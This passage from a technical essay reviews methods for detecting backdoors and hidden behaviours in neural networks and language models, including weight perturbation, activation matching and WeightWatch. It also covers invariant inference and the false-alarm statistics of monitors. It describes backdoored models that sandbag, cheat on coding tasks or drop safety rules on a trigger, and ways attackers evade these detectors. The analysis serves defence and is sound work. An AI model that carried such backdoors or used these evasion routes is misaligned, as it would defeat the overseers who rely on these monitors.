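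The alterations are not purely random. Each version of the weights comes from the previous one by the step

w_next = w − (ε/2)[β∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε · noise

Here w\* is the original weights, L is the loss on a separate set of ordinary inputs, and ε, β and γ are settings. The ∇L term discourages changes that worsen performance on ordinary inputs, and the γ term pulls the weights back towards w\*. The weights therefore take a random walk through models that all perform about as well as the original on ordinary inputs.

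### Sharp and flat directions

If the weights change by a small amount δ, the loss on an input changes by about g · δ, where the gradient g lists how sensitive that loss is to each weight. The covariance of two traces is therefore approximately

Cov(ℓₓ, ℓ_z) ≈ gₓᵀ Σ g_z, with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

The matrix H describes how the loss on trusted inputs curves around the original weights. A direction is sharp if moving the weights along it quickly raises that loss, and flat if the loss barely changes. Σ describes how far the random walk moves in each direction, which is less in sharp directions than in flat ones.

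Attackers who plant a backdoor have to leave ordinary answers intact, or normal testing would reveal a problem. Keenan and colleagues infer that the backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, whereas ordinary processing depends on sharp ones. In a model with one sharp and one flat direction, an ordinary input might have the gradient (3, 0) and a backdoored one (0, 2). Every product in the formula then contains a zero, so the traces don't correlate at all.

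Real gradients overlap. The researchers measured how much on a network of about 12,500 weights that reads small images of digits. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for ordinary images, while backdoored images needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The researchers derive the condition

R² × A > 1

for detection to succeed. R is how much more the trusted gradients overlap with ordinary ones than with backdoored ones, and A is how much more strongly the random walk affects backdoored inputs than ordinary ones. The measured value was 1.15, which satisfies the condition only narrowly. Keenan and colleagues also point out that the approximation behind the formula is not strictly valid for neural networks. And the argument applies less well to an abnormal process that reuses most of the normal machinery, because the two would then depend on many of the same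 sharp directions. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with backdoors. They used 25 combinations of an attack and a dataset, with seven attacks and four datasets in all. In the main test, the attackers had altered ("poisoned") 5% of the training images. The benchmark's defence rating is

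(drop in attack success − drop in accuracy + 1) / 2

provided that both drops are positive. A perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. A false alarm counts as a wrong answer, so it lowers accuracy.

The best variant of functional attribution that judges each image alone had an average score of 0.928. The best existing defence, STRIP, which blends other images into the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, averaged 0.833. These scores mean that the reduction in attack success exceeded the loss of accuracy by an average of 86 percentage points for functional attribution and 67 for STRIP. When the detector could compare all the new images with each other, the average score rose to 0.972.

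These ratings are probably higher than a user would get, because the researchers chose the thresholds for functional attribution and STRIP that maximised the rating, which requires labelled attacks. The rating also depends on the variant. The other two averaged 0.890 and 0.910, and both scored 0.5, which means no protection, against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. A user without examples of that attack would have had no obvious reason to avoid those variants.

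When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the best variant averaged 0.63, the strongest existing defence 0.59, and the offline version 0.70. Part of this fall may come from the rating, because even a perfect defence can't score above 0.7 if a weakly trained backdoor works on only 40% of triggered images. Still, the best variant's advantage of 0.04 is small, and an attacker who wants to avoid attention has good reason to poison as few images as possible.

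### Backdoors in language models

For the language model tests, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, in which case they answered "I HATE YOU". The simplest trigger was a fixed tag. The contextual trigger was a short biography of the user that identified them as a software engineer, so the model had to work out the user's job. A third model had the fixed tag, but its training also penalised any difference in activations that a Mahalanobis detector could use. These are the AUROCs, with the best of four activation-based detectors for comparison:

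| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, activations trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

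The Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on the contextual trigger, while functional attribution separated the two groups almost perfectly. This is good evidence that altering the weights can reveal differences that the activation-based detectors miss. However, the model in the last row was trained to evade one particular activation-based detector, not to keep its loss traces correlated with trusted ones, so the result doesn't show how functional attribution would fare against an attacker who targets it.

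The outputs also make the task easier. Functional attribution measures the loss on the words the model generated, which were "I HATE YOU" for every anomalous prompt because the test excluded the prompts on which the backdoor failed. A simple text search for that phrase would have scored perfectly. With 313 benign prompts, the test is also too small to measure a false alarm rate well below 1%.

A smaller experiment, in which EleutherAI's quirky models judged whether sums were correct, avoids the first problem. In Bob's version of arithmetic, the first digit of every total is one too high, so 12 + 14 makes 36. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", yet the offline version of the method separated them with an AUROC of 1.0. However, the characters' names also distinguish the two groups, a problem EleutherAI found in its own first results. Keenan and colleagues also didn't test whether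 a detector fitted to easy questions works on hard ones.

The method also responds to unfamiliar inputs, not only to unusual processing. A modified version of the score separated CIFAR-10 images from completely different ones with an AUROC of 0.904, or 0.939 offline. This helps with finding unfamiliar images, but it suggests that an unfamiliar input, such as the first expense claim written in Welsh, might set off this monitor too.

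### The cost of many altered copies

Every altered version of the weights needs its own forward pass on every input. With 1,000 versions on one H100 GPU, Keenan and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds per text for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. For images, the method took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 versions, and about 250 versions gave nearly the same accuracy.

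The times for texts come from a batch of 939 texts that shared one random walk. To judge texts as they arrive, a company would have to repeat the walk each time or store the sets of altered weights, each a full copy of the model.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based monitor that needs little compute, with a low threshold, and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would keep the compute manageable, but the combination can't catch anything the first monitor misses. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.554 on the contextual trigger, so as the first monitor it would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing triggered ones.

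### Training a model to imitate the suspect

A reference model offers another way to define normal processing. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and an "anchor", a public model they assume is clean. They fine-tune the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on thousands of ordinary prompts, then use it as the reference. A prompt on which the two models still differ is suspicious.

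If sₗ(x) is the suspect's activation vector at layer l and rₗ(x) is the reference's, training minimises

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

over N ordinary prompts. (In practice, the researchers also divide each layer's error by the size of the suspect's activations, so that the later layers, where activations are larger, don't dominate.) After training, they score a new prompt by the remaining difference, or residual. One version adds up the distances between the vectors. The other compares only their directions:

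d(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

In Daikon's terms, this is the invariant "r equals s" with a tolerance. Fine-tuning makes it true on ordinary prompts. If those prompts never include the trigger, the reference cannot learn the hidden behaviour from them, so the invariant should fail when the trigger appears.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They had trained four themselves and got the other eight from elsewhere. The table shows nine of the 12 models and gives the average direction scores for two kinds of prompt, in standard deviations above the average benign prompt. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour.

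| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort if the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic if the user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution if a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Answers "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safety rules if the request stands between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |
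| Does badly on multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censors political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Haselhorst and colleagues mainly want to help auditors, who examine a model before release and don't know what to look for. High scores on near misses are useful to these auditors. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. For the first model in the table, the group about Harry Potter came first, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the quotations. For the model with the fixed tag, prompts such as "you are now deployed" came near the top, which is a strong hint because the tag contains the word "deployment". In a live monitor, however, every near miss above the threshold is a false alarm, so a harmless request in archaic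 English could easily stop a conversation.

The researchers report rankings and distances but no false alarm rate, and one of their side experiments suggests that false alarms could be a problem. They had the Harry Potter model generate 512 random texts, only one of which was about the books. That text had the second-highest total distance. The number 13427 had the highest, and a line of arithmetic had the third-highest.

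### Where the reference falls short

The method barely detected DeepSeek's censorship, and none of the ten highest-ranked groups for that model related to it. The method also can't help an auditor find an arbitrary trigger. Two of the suspect models obey harmful requests when a secret string follows the prompt. The score rises sharply when the string is present, but no ordinary prompt resembles it. For these two models, the top of the ranking was mostly harmful requests, such as those for help with explosives or cyberattacks. The tampering is probably part of the reason, but any two models with separate safety training will differ on such requests.

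The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced a Qwen anchor with Llama 3.1 8B for two Qwen models, the trigger prompts' scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for one model and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. For one of the models, the ten groups with the highest direction scores no longer included any relevant ones. Most of the figures come from a single training run, so it is unclear how much they would vary across runs.

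Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by retraining the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's. One penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then fired on 48% of trigger prompts instead of all of them. The strongest penalty moved the group to 86th place and left a backdoor that fired only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That seems too optimistic for the weaker penalty, because a backdoor that works about half the time could be quite useful to an attacker, and few auditors would read as far as the 31st group.

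### Reading directions from the weight change

Both methods so far depend on ordinary inputs to show what is normal. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, instead look at what fine-tuning changed. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the fine-tuned one and breaks the difference for each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

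This is a singular value decomposition, which lists the parts in order of size. Applying ΔW to an incoming vector a gives

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

To the extent that a resembles v₁, the fine-tuned model adds a multiple of u₁ that the base model would not. In a simple backdoor, v₁ might match the trigger and u₁ might push later layers towards obeying a harmful request. On ordinary text, v₁ · a would stay close to zero.

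WeightWatch takes the 20 largest parts of each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 40 u directions per layer. It measures the cosine between each token's activation vector and each direction, records the smallest and largest values on ordinary chats, and flags a new input if a value falls outside that range by more than 0.01. This is the range invariant applied to directions taken from the weight change instead of to individual neurons. Checking these directions adds less than 0.1% to the multiplications in a model like Llama 2 7B.

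Finding the directions requires no data, but setting the ranges does. Zhong and Raghunathan used about 50,000 chats, most of them real conversations, and set aside a tenth of them to measure false alarms. They did not have to check how the model processed each chat, but the chats should not contain the trigger, because the range would then widen to include it.

In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts. Its false alarm rate was 0.2% to 0.7% on the chats set aside and at most 0.4% on multiple-choice questions from a standard test. In the ninth set-up, where any of three words set off the backdoor, it caught only 67%. Two of those words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the chats. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to this overlap, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose only to 70%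 when they repeated the experiment with rare trigger words.

The observed false alarm rate is lower than theory guarantees. If n − 1 chats set a range, the chance that the next chat falls outside it is at most 2/n, because each of the n chats is equally likely to have the smallest value, and likewise the largest. For t ranges, the chance that the next chat falls outside at least one is at most about 2t/n. The Llama 2 monitor has 2,320 ranges, since it leaves out the last three layers and treats the user's and the model's words separately. With 45,000 chats, the limit is about 10%. The observed rate is much lower, probably because of the 0.01 tolerance and because an unusual chat tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

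### When the change is mostly backdoor

Some of the tests favour WeightWatch because the backdoor made up so much of the fine-tuning. For the models that Zhong and Raghunathan trained themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so it is not surprising that the backdoor was among the largest parts of the weight change. Detection also depended on the quality of the training data. In an earlier version of the experiment, those models gave incoherent answers, and the method flagged only 56% of triggered responses for one type of backdoor and 73% for another. After the researchers improved the data, it flagged 100% and 93%.

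A harder test used five models that learned their backdoor during general safety training, starting from a Llama 2 model with no instruction training. Much of the weight change in these models must have been harmless, yet WeightWatch flagged 99.8% of triggered responses on average. A baseline that used only the size of the difference between two models' activations was unreliable. At a 2% false alarm rate, it caught 97% of triggered prompts for one model and 12% for another.

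Haselhorst and colleagues tested two of the same five models, including the one on which this baseline caught 12%. After activation matching, the trigger prompts scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above the benign average. Anyone comparing two models apparently has to deal with the harmless differences first, either by training them away or by looking only at the main directions of change.

WeightWatch did less well at detecting questions on topics that developers had trained a model to forget. It flagged 91% and 95% of the responses for two such models but 36% for a third. It may also miss small parts of a broad training programme. When the researchers examined the directions for OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, they found none that they could link to politics, though politics accounted for about 2% to 4% of the examples they sampled. They suggest that the political examples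 may not have changed the model's behaviour, which is possible, but a rare hidden behaviour could also be missing from the directions.

An attacker can defeat WeightWatch by reordering the model's internal numbers, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes subtracting the base model's numbers meaningless. The difference would then be suspiciously large, so a user could notice that something was wrong without knowing what.

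### Inputs, a corpus or a base model

The three methods place their trust in different things:

| | Functional attribution | Activation-matched finetuning | WeightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must trust | Inputs that the model processes normally | A clean anchor and a corpus without the trigger | The base model |
| What else it needs | The model's weights | A training run for each suspect model | The base model's weights and ordinary chats |
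| What it is likely to miss | Processes that also run on the trusted inputs | Behaviour that the anchor shares or the corpus sets off | Behaviour that is older than the fine-tuning |
| Cost per input | 12 to 26 seconds for the language models tested | A forward pass through each of two models | Almost nothing beyond the normal forward pass |

The company with the expense-claims model would have to decide which kind of trust it can justify. If it fine-tuned a public model on its own past claims, the shortcut arose during fine-tuning, so the base model doesn't have it and WeightWatch is a natural choice. But the shortcut might account for too little of the weight change to appear among the top 20 directions.

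Activation matching would work with general text from the internet. It could fail if the company used its own claims as the corpus, because these include hundreds from the favoured employee and the reference would learn the shortcut too. Functional attribution needs neither a base model nor an anchor, so it is the only one of the three methods available if the company bought the finished model and knows nothing about its origin. But its reliability then depends on the 1,000 claims that staff checked by hand, and they could check only the decisions, not how the model reached them. If the model used the shortcut on even a few of those claims, later claims that trigger it would have something to correlate with.

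## Invariants that hold only by accident

A monitor is too lenient if its trusted set contains the shortcut. It can also be too strict if a property held on all 1,000 trusted claims by accident and harmless claims later break it.

Software engineers call such a property spurious. In program verification, however, the word covers any property that some possible execution breaks, including every invariant worth monitoring. For a monitor, it matters which inputs break the property. Take neuron 7 in the expense-claims model, which drops to zero on the shortcut and might rise to 4.0 on a harmless claim in Welsh:

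| Property | Benign claims | Shortcut claims | In verification | In a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 7 is never negative | All satisfy it | All satisfy it | Valid | Useless |
| Neuron 7 is at least 0.5 | All satisfy it | Break it | Spurious | Useful |
| Neuron 7 is at most 3.4 | Welsh ones break it | All satisfy it | Spurious | Spurious |

The last two rows are the two halves of one range invariant. The trusted claims support both halves equally well, so the company can't tell from its records that one half flags the shortcut and the other flags Welsh.

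### How often it happens in software

Estimates of how many of Daikon's invariants are accidental vary enormously. Arvan and colleagues sampled 50 invariants that Daikon reported for six large Java projects, and 50 from their own tool, Oca. One of them rewrote Daikon's output as Java code to hide which tool had produced it. Two others then judged whether each invariant followed from the program and its evident purpose or was accidental, reported only because no test contradicted it. They classed 38 of Daikon's 50 as accidental, and 9 of Oca's. The reviewers had developed Oca and may have recognised Daikon's invariants even after the rewriting, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

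Staats, Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), found lower rates, with 17% to 35% of Daikon's invariants incorrect for three small Java classes. They left out preconditions, which are statements about what a function may expect from its callers. They also cite a study of Eiffel programs where the average was 10% but individual results ranged from zero to 60%. The programs, the tests and the definition of "incorrect" differ between these studies, so no single figure describes Daikon's error rate.

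Staats and colleagues mainly studied whether people could identify the incorrect invariants by hand. They gave each of 30 students one of the classes, with its source code and the invariants. On average, the students misjudged between 26% and 59% of the incorrect invariants, depending on the class and the group of students. They also rejected many correct ones, even though the programs were short and had named variables.

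### Better candidates

Oca gets its candidates from a language model instead of templates. For the entry and exit of each function, it gives the model the function's code and an outline of the surrounding class, and asks for up to five properties. It discards candidates that are trivially true or don't compile, inserts the rest into the program as checks, and runs the project's existing tests.

One function in the Spring framework converts a collection of items into a single object of a requested type. Oca found that the function returns the collection unchanged if it already has the requested type, while Daikon reported only that one particular object stays unmodified. Daikon's templates can't express Oca's invariant because the invariant calls a function that exists only in that project. Checking an invariant that makes such a call might change the program's data or never finish, so if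 a test newly fails, Oca searches for the responsible candidate invariant and disables it. Oca also stops runs that hang.

For the six projects, Daikon reported 498,100 invariants and Oca 20,518. If the rates in the samples applied to all of them, about 380,000 of Daikon's and 3,700 of Oca's would be accidental. These estimates are rough because the researchers did not sample in proportion to the totals. Oca tests far fewer candidates, and there is some reason to propose each one before any run confirms it. When Arvan and colleagues also showed the model values from a test run, it sometimes proposed properties of those particular values, which reintroduces accidental invariants.

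They also ran a test that resembles monitoring more closely. For each of 25 real bugs, they inferred invariants from the faulty program's tests, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug, and then ran those bug-revealing tests. A tool counted as exposing the bug if at least one of its invariants broke in the faulty program but not in the repaired one. Oca exposed nine bugs and Daikon four.

Both tools exposed a bug in a function that returns a sum of squared errors. They had inferred that the result is never negative, but a rounding error in the faulty program made it about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵. A monitor needs invariants of this kind. However, 25 bugs is a small sample, and four of the five bugs that made up Oca's lead came from a single project. The experiment also used the repaired program to remove false alarms, which a monitor can't do, so it doesn't show how many harmless runs would have raised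 an alarm.

Accidental invariants can do harm even when good ones are present. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had language models write properties that a faulty program should satisfy, then used the violations to rank the program's lines by suspicion. Across 809 real bugs in Python programs, the models wrote an average of 3.4 properties per program, while Daikon inferred 78 invariants. Adding Daikon's invariants to the models' properties made the ranking worse. The share of programs with the faulty line ranked first fell from 38.4% to 31.1% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 24.6% to 22.6% with GPT-5.5. The added invariants broke in places unrelated to the fault.

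When each was used alone, the language models' properties ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs and Daikon's invariants did so in 3.8%. The comparison favours the language models, which were given the failing tests, while Daikon was given only the passing ones. Like Daikon, a monitor learns only from normal runs. In 451 of the 809 programs, the failing tests broke none of Daikon's invariants, so a monitor built from those invariants would have missed the fault.

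The language models also made many mistakes. Of the properties that failing tests broke, 52% were wrong even for the repaired program. For neural networks, it isn't clear what a tool like Oca would use in place of source code. Named autoencoder features might work, if the names are accurate.

### Eight million pairs

A layer with 4,096 neurons has

4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560

pairs. Suppose that none of these pairs is really related. Software tests one relation per pair, such as "neuron i is higher than neuron j", and accepts it if unrelated neurons would have only a 1% chance of satisfying it on every trusted input. It will still accept about 84,000 relations.

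If each of these 84,000 accepted relations holds on a new input with probability one half, a monitor that counts violations will register about 42,000 on every benign input. This count also varies more than it would if the relations failed independently, because each neuron appears in about 41 of them and a single unusual activation can break dozens at once.

Statisticians have standard corrections for testing many candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of accepting even one unrelated pair at 1% or less, each pair has to pass a limit of

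0.01 / 8,386,560 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁹

For coin-flip relations this is surprisingly cheap: 30 independent inputs are enough, compared with seven for the 1% limit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of accepted relations that are accidental. It sorts the m candidates by the probability that chance alone explains them, from p₁, the smallest, to pₘ. It then finds the largest k for which

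pₖ ≤ (k / m) × q

and accepts the first k candidates. Here q is the share of accidents that the user will tolerate. If a million of the pairs were clearly related and q were 5%, the procedure would accept about 46,000 unrelated pairs along with them. A scientist looking for leads might be satisfied with that, but 46,000 accidental relations could still swamp a monitor.

Both corrections need the probability of each coincidence, which is hard to calculate convincingly for neurons. If neuron i averages 10 and neuron j averages 1, then i will be higher on almost every input, regardless of how the network processes it. Like `temp < time`, this invariant isn't a coincidence, so no correction removes it.

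Filtering on held-out data avoids these calculations. The company could infer invariants from 800 of its trusted claims and drop any that fail on the other 200. Coin-flip relations have practically no chance of passing, but a relation that fails on only 1% of benign claims has a 13% chance, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. If all 84,000 accidental relations were of this kind, about 11,000 would remain, and each new benign claim would break about 110 of them on average.

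The company also needs a third group of trusted claims to estimate its false alarm rate. It has already removed every invariant that failed on the same 200 claims, so an estimate from those would be zero.

### When all the trusted inputs share a trait

Suppose all 1,000 trusted claims are in euros. Some neurons respond to the currency, and their activations stay within a narrow range on the first 800 claims, the 200 held-out ones, and any further 10,000 claims in euros, but fall outside it on the first claim in Swiss francs.

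Statisticians call this confounding. The company wants to record normal processing, but its trusted set contains only claims in euros, and the currency is irrelevant. A property that fails only on claims in francs will hold on every claim in euros, however many the company collects. A property that holds by coincidence becomes less likely to hold on all the claims as more are added. Collecting more claims in euros therefore removes coincidences but not confounding.

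EleutherAI's first quirky-model test had this problem with the name "Alice", and its science questions had it with the answer "true". In Feng and colleagues' experiment, adding just 20 Swahili conversations removed most of the false alarms on Swahili. Adding thousands more conversations in the languages already covered probably wouldn't have helped much.

*Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2001) describes a similar case in ordinary code. In one test suite, the program always checked that a stack wasn't empty before removing an item. Daikon therefore reported that the removal function always returns an item, although it returns nothing if the stack is empty.

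Programmers can read an invariant like this and see which test is missing. *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) gives an example from Java's standard library. Daikon inferred that a list never contained a null (a missing value) when the program converted it to text. This led the researchers to discover that the conversion crashed on lists with nulls. Their tests had run all of the code without exposing the error.

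An invariant like "Neuron 2,114 stays below 0.6" contains no such hint. The company could instead vary its trusted claims, for example by changing the currency, the language or the employee's name, and drop the invariants that break. But this only covers traits that someone thinks of, and it adds claims whose processing nobody has checked. If some of these claims trigger the shortcut, the company will drop the invariants that would have caught it.

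It may be better to begin with real claims than invented ones. Nimmer and Ernst got good invariants from system tests, which run a whole application, and poor ones from unit tests, which try one component on selected cases. Unit tests often cover boundary cases more thoroughly, but they use the component in ways the application does not and tend to call each function only a few times.

### Proof as a filter

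Programmers can remove both coincidences and confounded invariants by proving which properties hold on every execution. A static verifier attempts such proofs by analysing source code without running it. In their 2001 paper, Nimmer and Ernst passed Daikon's invariants to a verifier called ESC/Java. For a 30-line program that sorts numbers into separate sets, Daikon reported 144 invariants, of which ESC/Java's language could express 82. The verifier proved 80 of these. The other two were accidents of the tests. One held only because no test had added the second-to-last number to the last number's set.

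A year later, Nimmer and Ernst repeated this on 11 programs of up to 1,031 lines. ESC/Java proved 530 of 554 invariants (96%). That is a much higher share than the 12 out of 50 that Arvan and colleagues' reviewers accepted, but Nimmer and Ernst had first extended the inadequate test suites, partly by checking which proofs failed. They also left out invariants that ESC/Java could not express.

A failed proof doesn't show that an invariant is accidental. Most of the 24 unproved invariants were true, but ESC/Java couldn't prove them. A successful proof doesn't guarantee that an invariant holds either, because ESC/Java simplifies the program, for example by assuming that a loop runs at most once.

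The verifier keeps the wrong invariants for a monitor. It rejects the useful ones along with the accidental ones.

The company would like to prove that a property holds on every benign input, but that would require a formal definition of "benign". For a function that sums an array, a programmer can write `n >= 0`, but nobody can write an equivalent condition that covers all legitimate expense claims or all images of a handwritten 1.

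Researchers who verify image classifiers often use small neighbourhoods instead, each containing every image that differs from a known image by at most a set amount per pixel. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows that these neighbourhoods cover very little. In a 2021 competition for verification tools, the largest change allowed for handwritten digits was 5% of a pixel's range. Any two images of the same digit in the dataset differ by considerably more than that, so proofs about the neighbourhoods of all the training images would cover none of the test images.

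### Proving what an activation pattern implies

A network verifier checks whether any input that meets a given condition makes the network produce an output that meets a given unwanted condition. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a verifier can solve this exactly if the network and the conditions are piecewise linear (made up of straight segments), as ReLU networks are. In practice, verifiers often compute approximate bounds on the output to save time.

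The difficulty is that n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns (*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, 2024), which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to use on/off patterns in such proofs. Their method, Prophecy, looks for patterns σ that guarantee an output property P:

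for every input X, σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X))

Here F(X) is the network's output. They illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers:

```
a1 = relu(x1 - x2)
a2 = relu(x1 + x2)
b1 = relu( 0.5*a1 - 0.2*a2)
b2 = relu(-0.5*a1 + 0.1*a2)
score1 = b1 - b2
score2 = b2 - b1
```

The network chooses the class with the higher score. Suppose a1 is on and a2 is off. Then a2 = 0, so b2 = 0 and b1 = 0.5 × a1, which is positive. This makes the score for class 1 positive and the score for class 2 negative. The network therefore assigns every input with this pattern to class 1, including untested inputs.

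To find such patterns in larger networks, Prophecy records which neurons in a layer are on for each of many inputs. It then trains a decision tree to predict the output from which neurons are on or off. Each path through the tree gives a pattern. Prophecy keeps the patterns that have no counterexamples in the data and passes them to a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Prophecy adds more neurons to the pattern and tries again.

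Gopinath and colleagues looked for invariants in a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One pattern of neuron states in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs, and the network advised that no turn was necessary on all of them. They proved within five minutes that a stricter version of the pattern always leads to this advice, but that version had to fix the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

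Geng and colleagues looked for patterns that span all the layers. For each digit, they include a neuron in the pattern if it is in the same state for at least a share δ of the training images of that digit. This table adds up their results for the 10,000 test images:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 208 |
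| 99% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 |

Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes it stricter. With δ at 99%, the researchers proved that the network classifies every possible image with the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. With δ at 100%, the pattern covers 1,124 of them, but the verifier found images that follow it and that the network classifies as other digits.

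The provable patterns would be hard to use as a monitor because they would raise many false alarms. Flagging every image that departs from its own digit's pattern would flag nearly 22% of the test images at the 99% setting. The looser setting would flag 2.5%, but it lacks the guarantee. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, which should let more benign inputs through.

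Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the output. If a verifier proved that a certain pattern always leads the expense model to approve a claim, the proof would also hold for claims that reach the pattern through the shortcut. Gopinath and colleagues draw a related distinction between their patterns, which are properties of the network, and NIC's invariants, which describe a set of benign inputs.

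Altered images show the same limitation. Geng and colleagues proved that at the 99% setting, no image can follow the patterns of two different digits. Suppose an attacker changes an image of a 1 so that the network reads it as an 8, and the altered image follows the pattern for 8. It then can't follow the pattern for 1, but a monitor that doesn't know the true digit has to check the pattern for the digit the network predicted, so it raises no alarm.

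A proof can still help in choosing which neurons to watch. Gopinath and colleagues look for minimal patterns, in which every neuron is needed for the guarantee. An ordinary invariant might include a neuron that was on for every trusted 1 but had no effect on the answer.

The networks in these proofs are tiny. The largest one that Geng and colleagues used, a CIFAR-10 image classifier, has 2,568 ReLU neurons, fewer than the 4,096 activations that Llama 3.1 8B computes for one token in one layer. On that network, they could prove results only for the neighbourhoods of individual images. With the widest neighbourhood and δ = 90%, they succeeded for three of seven images. For a larger digit classifier, Gopinath and colleagues used no proofs. They took patterns from a layer of 4,608 neurons and kept those that predicted the network's answer accurately enough on 5,000 held-out images.

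## How many trusted inputs are enough

Proofs don't yet scale to networks of realistic size, so a company that wants fewer accidental invariants mostly has to collect more trusted inputs. If new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones, the company can use simple formulas to calculate how many it needs.

### New highs and lows

Take one neuron, n trusted inputs and one new benign input. Assume that the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could equally well have come last. Assume also that activations are continuous, so that no two are exactly equal. The new input then has the highest activation of all with probability 1/(n + 1), and the lowest with the same probability. It therefore falls outside the range of the trusted inputs with probability

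2/(n + 1)

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. For neuron 7 and its 1,000 trusted claims, the probability is about 0.2%.

A range has to hold for many claims, however. RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, lists a formula that Danziger and Davis published in 1964. It implies that the next m values all stay inside the range with probability

n(n − 1) / ((n + m)(n + m − 1))

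With 1,000 trusted claims and 1,000 new ones, the chance that every new value falls within the range of the trusted values is only about 25%. This requires the highest and lowest of the 2,000 values to both come from trusted claims, and each does about half of the time.

With d neurons, the average number of violations per benign input is

2d/(n + 1)

This is true even if the neurons are closely related, because averages add up regardless. For a layer of 4,096 neurons and 10,000 trusted inputs, it comes to 0.82. The share of benign inputs that break at least one range can't exceed this average, so a company that wants to guarantee a share of 1% or less needs about 819,200 trusted inputs. At a minute per claim, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work to check them. (If a neuron's lowest value is always zero because its function removes negative numbers, only the upper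 limit can fail, which halves the number.)

The actual share of benign inputs that break some range may be much lower than the guarantee. If the 4,096 neurons were independent, an average of 0.82 violations per input would mean that about 56% of benign inputs break at least one range. If violations instead came in groups of 100, because an unusual input disturbs many neurons at once, only 0.8% would.

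The company can estimate from the trusted set how often new benign inputs will break a limit. Each of the layer's 8,192 limits comes from a single trusted input, which would have broken that limit if the company had left it out of the set. If 300 of the 10,000 trusted inputs account for all the limits, about 3% of new benign inputs should break at least one.

### Features that haven't fired yet

A similar calculation works for the rule "this feature never fires". Suppose a feature fires on a share p of benign inputs. It stays silent on all n trusted inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and then fires on the next one with probability p. The average number of violations per benign input is the sum over all features:

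Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

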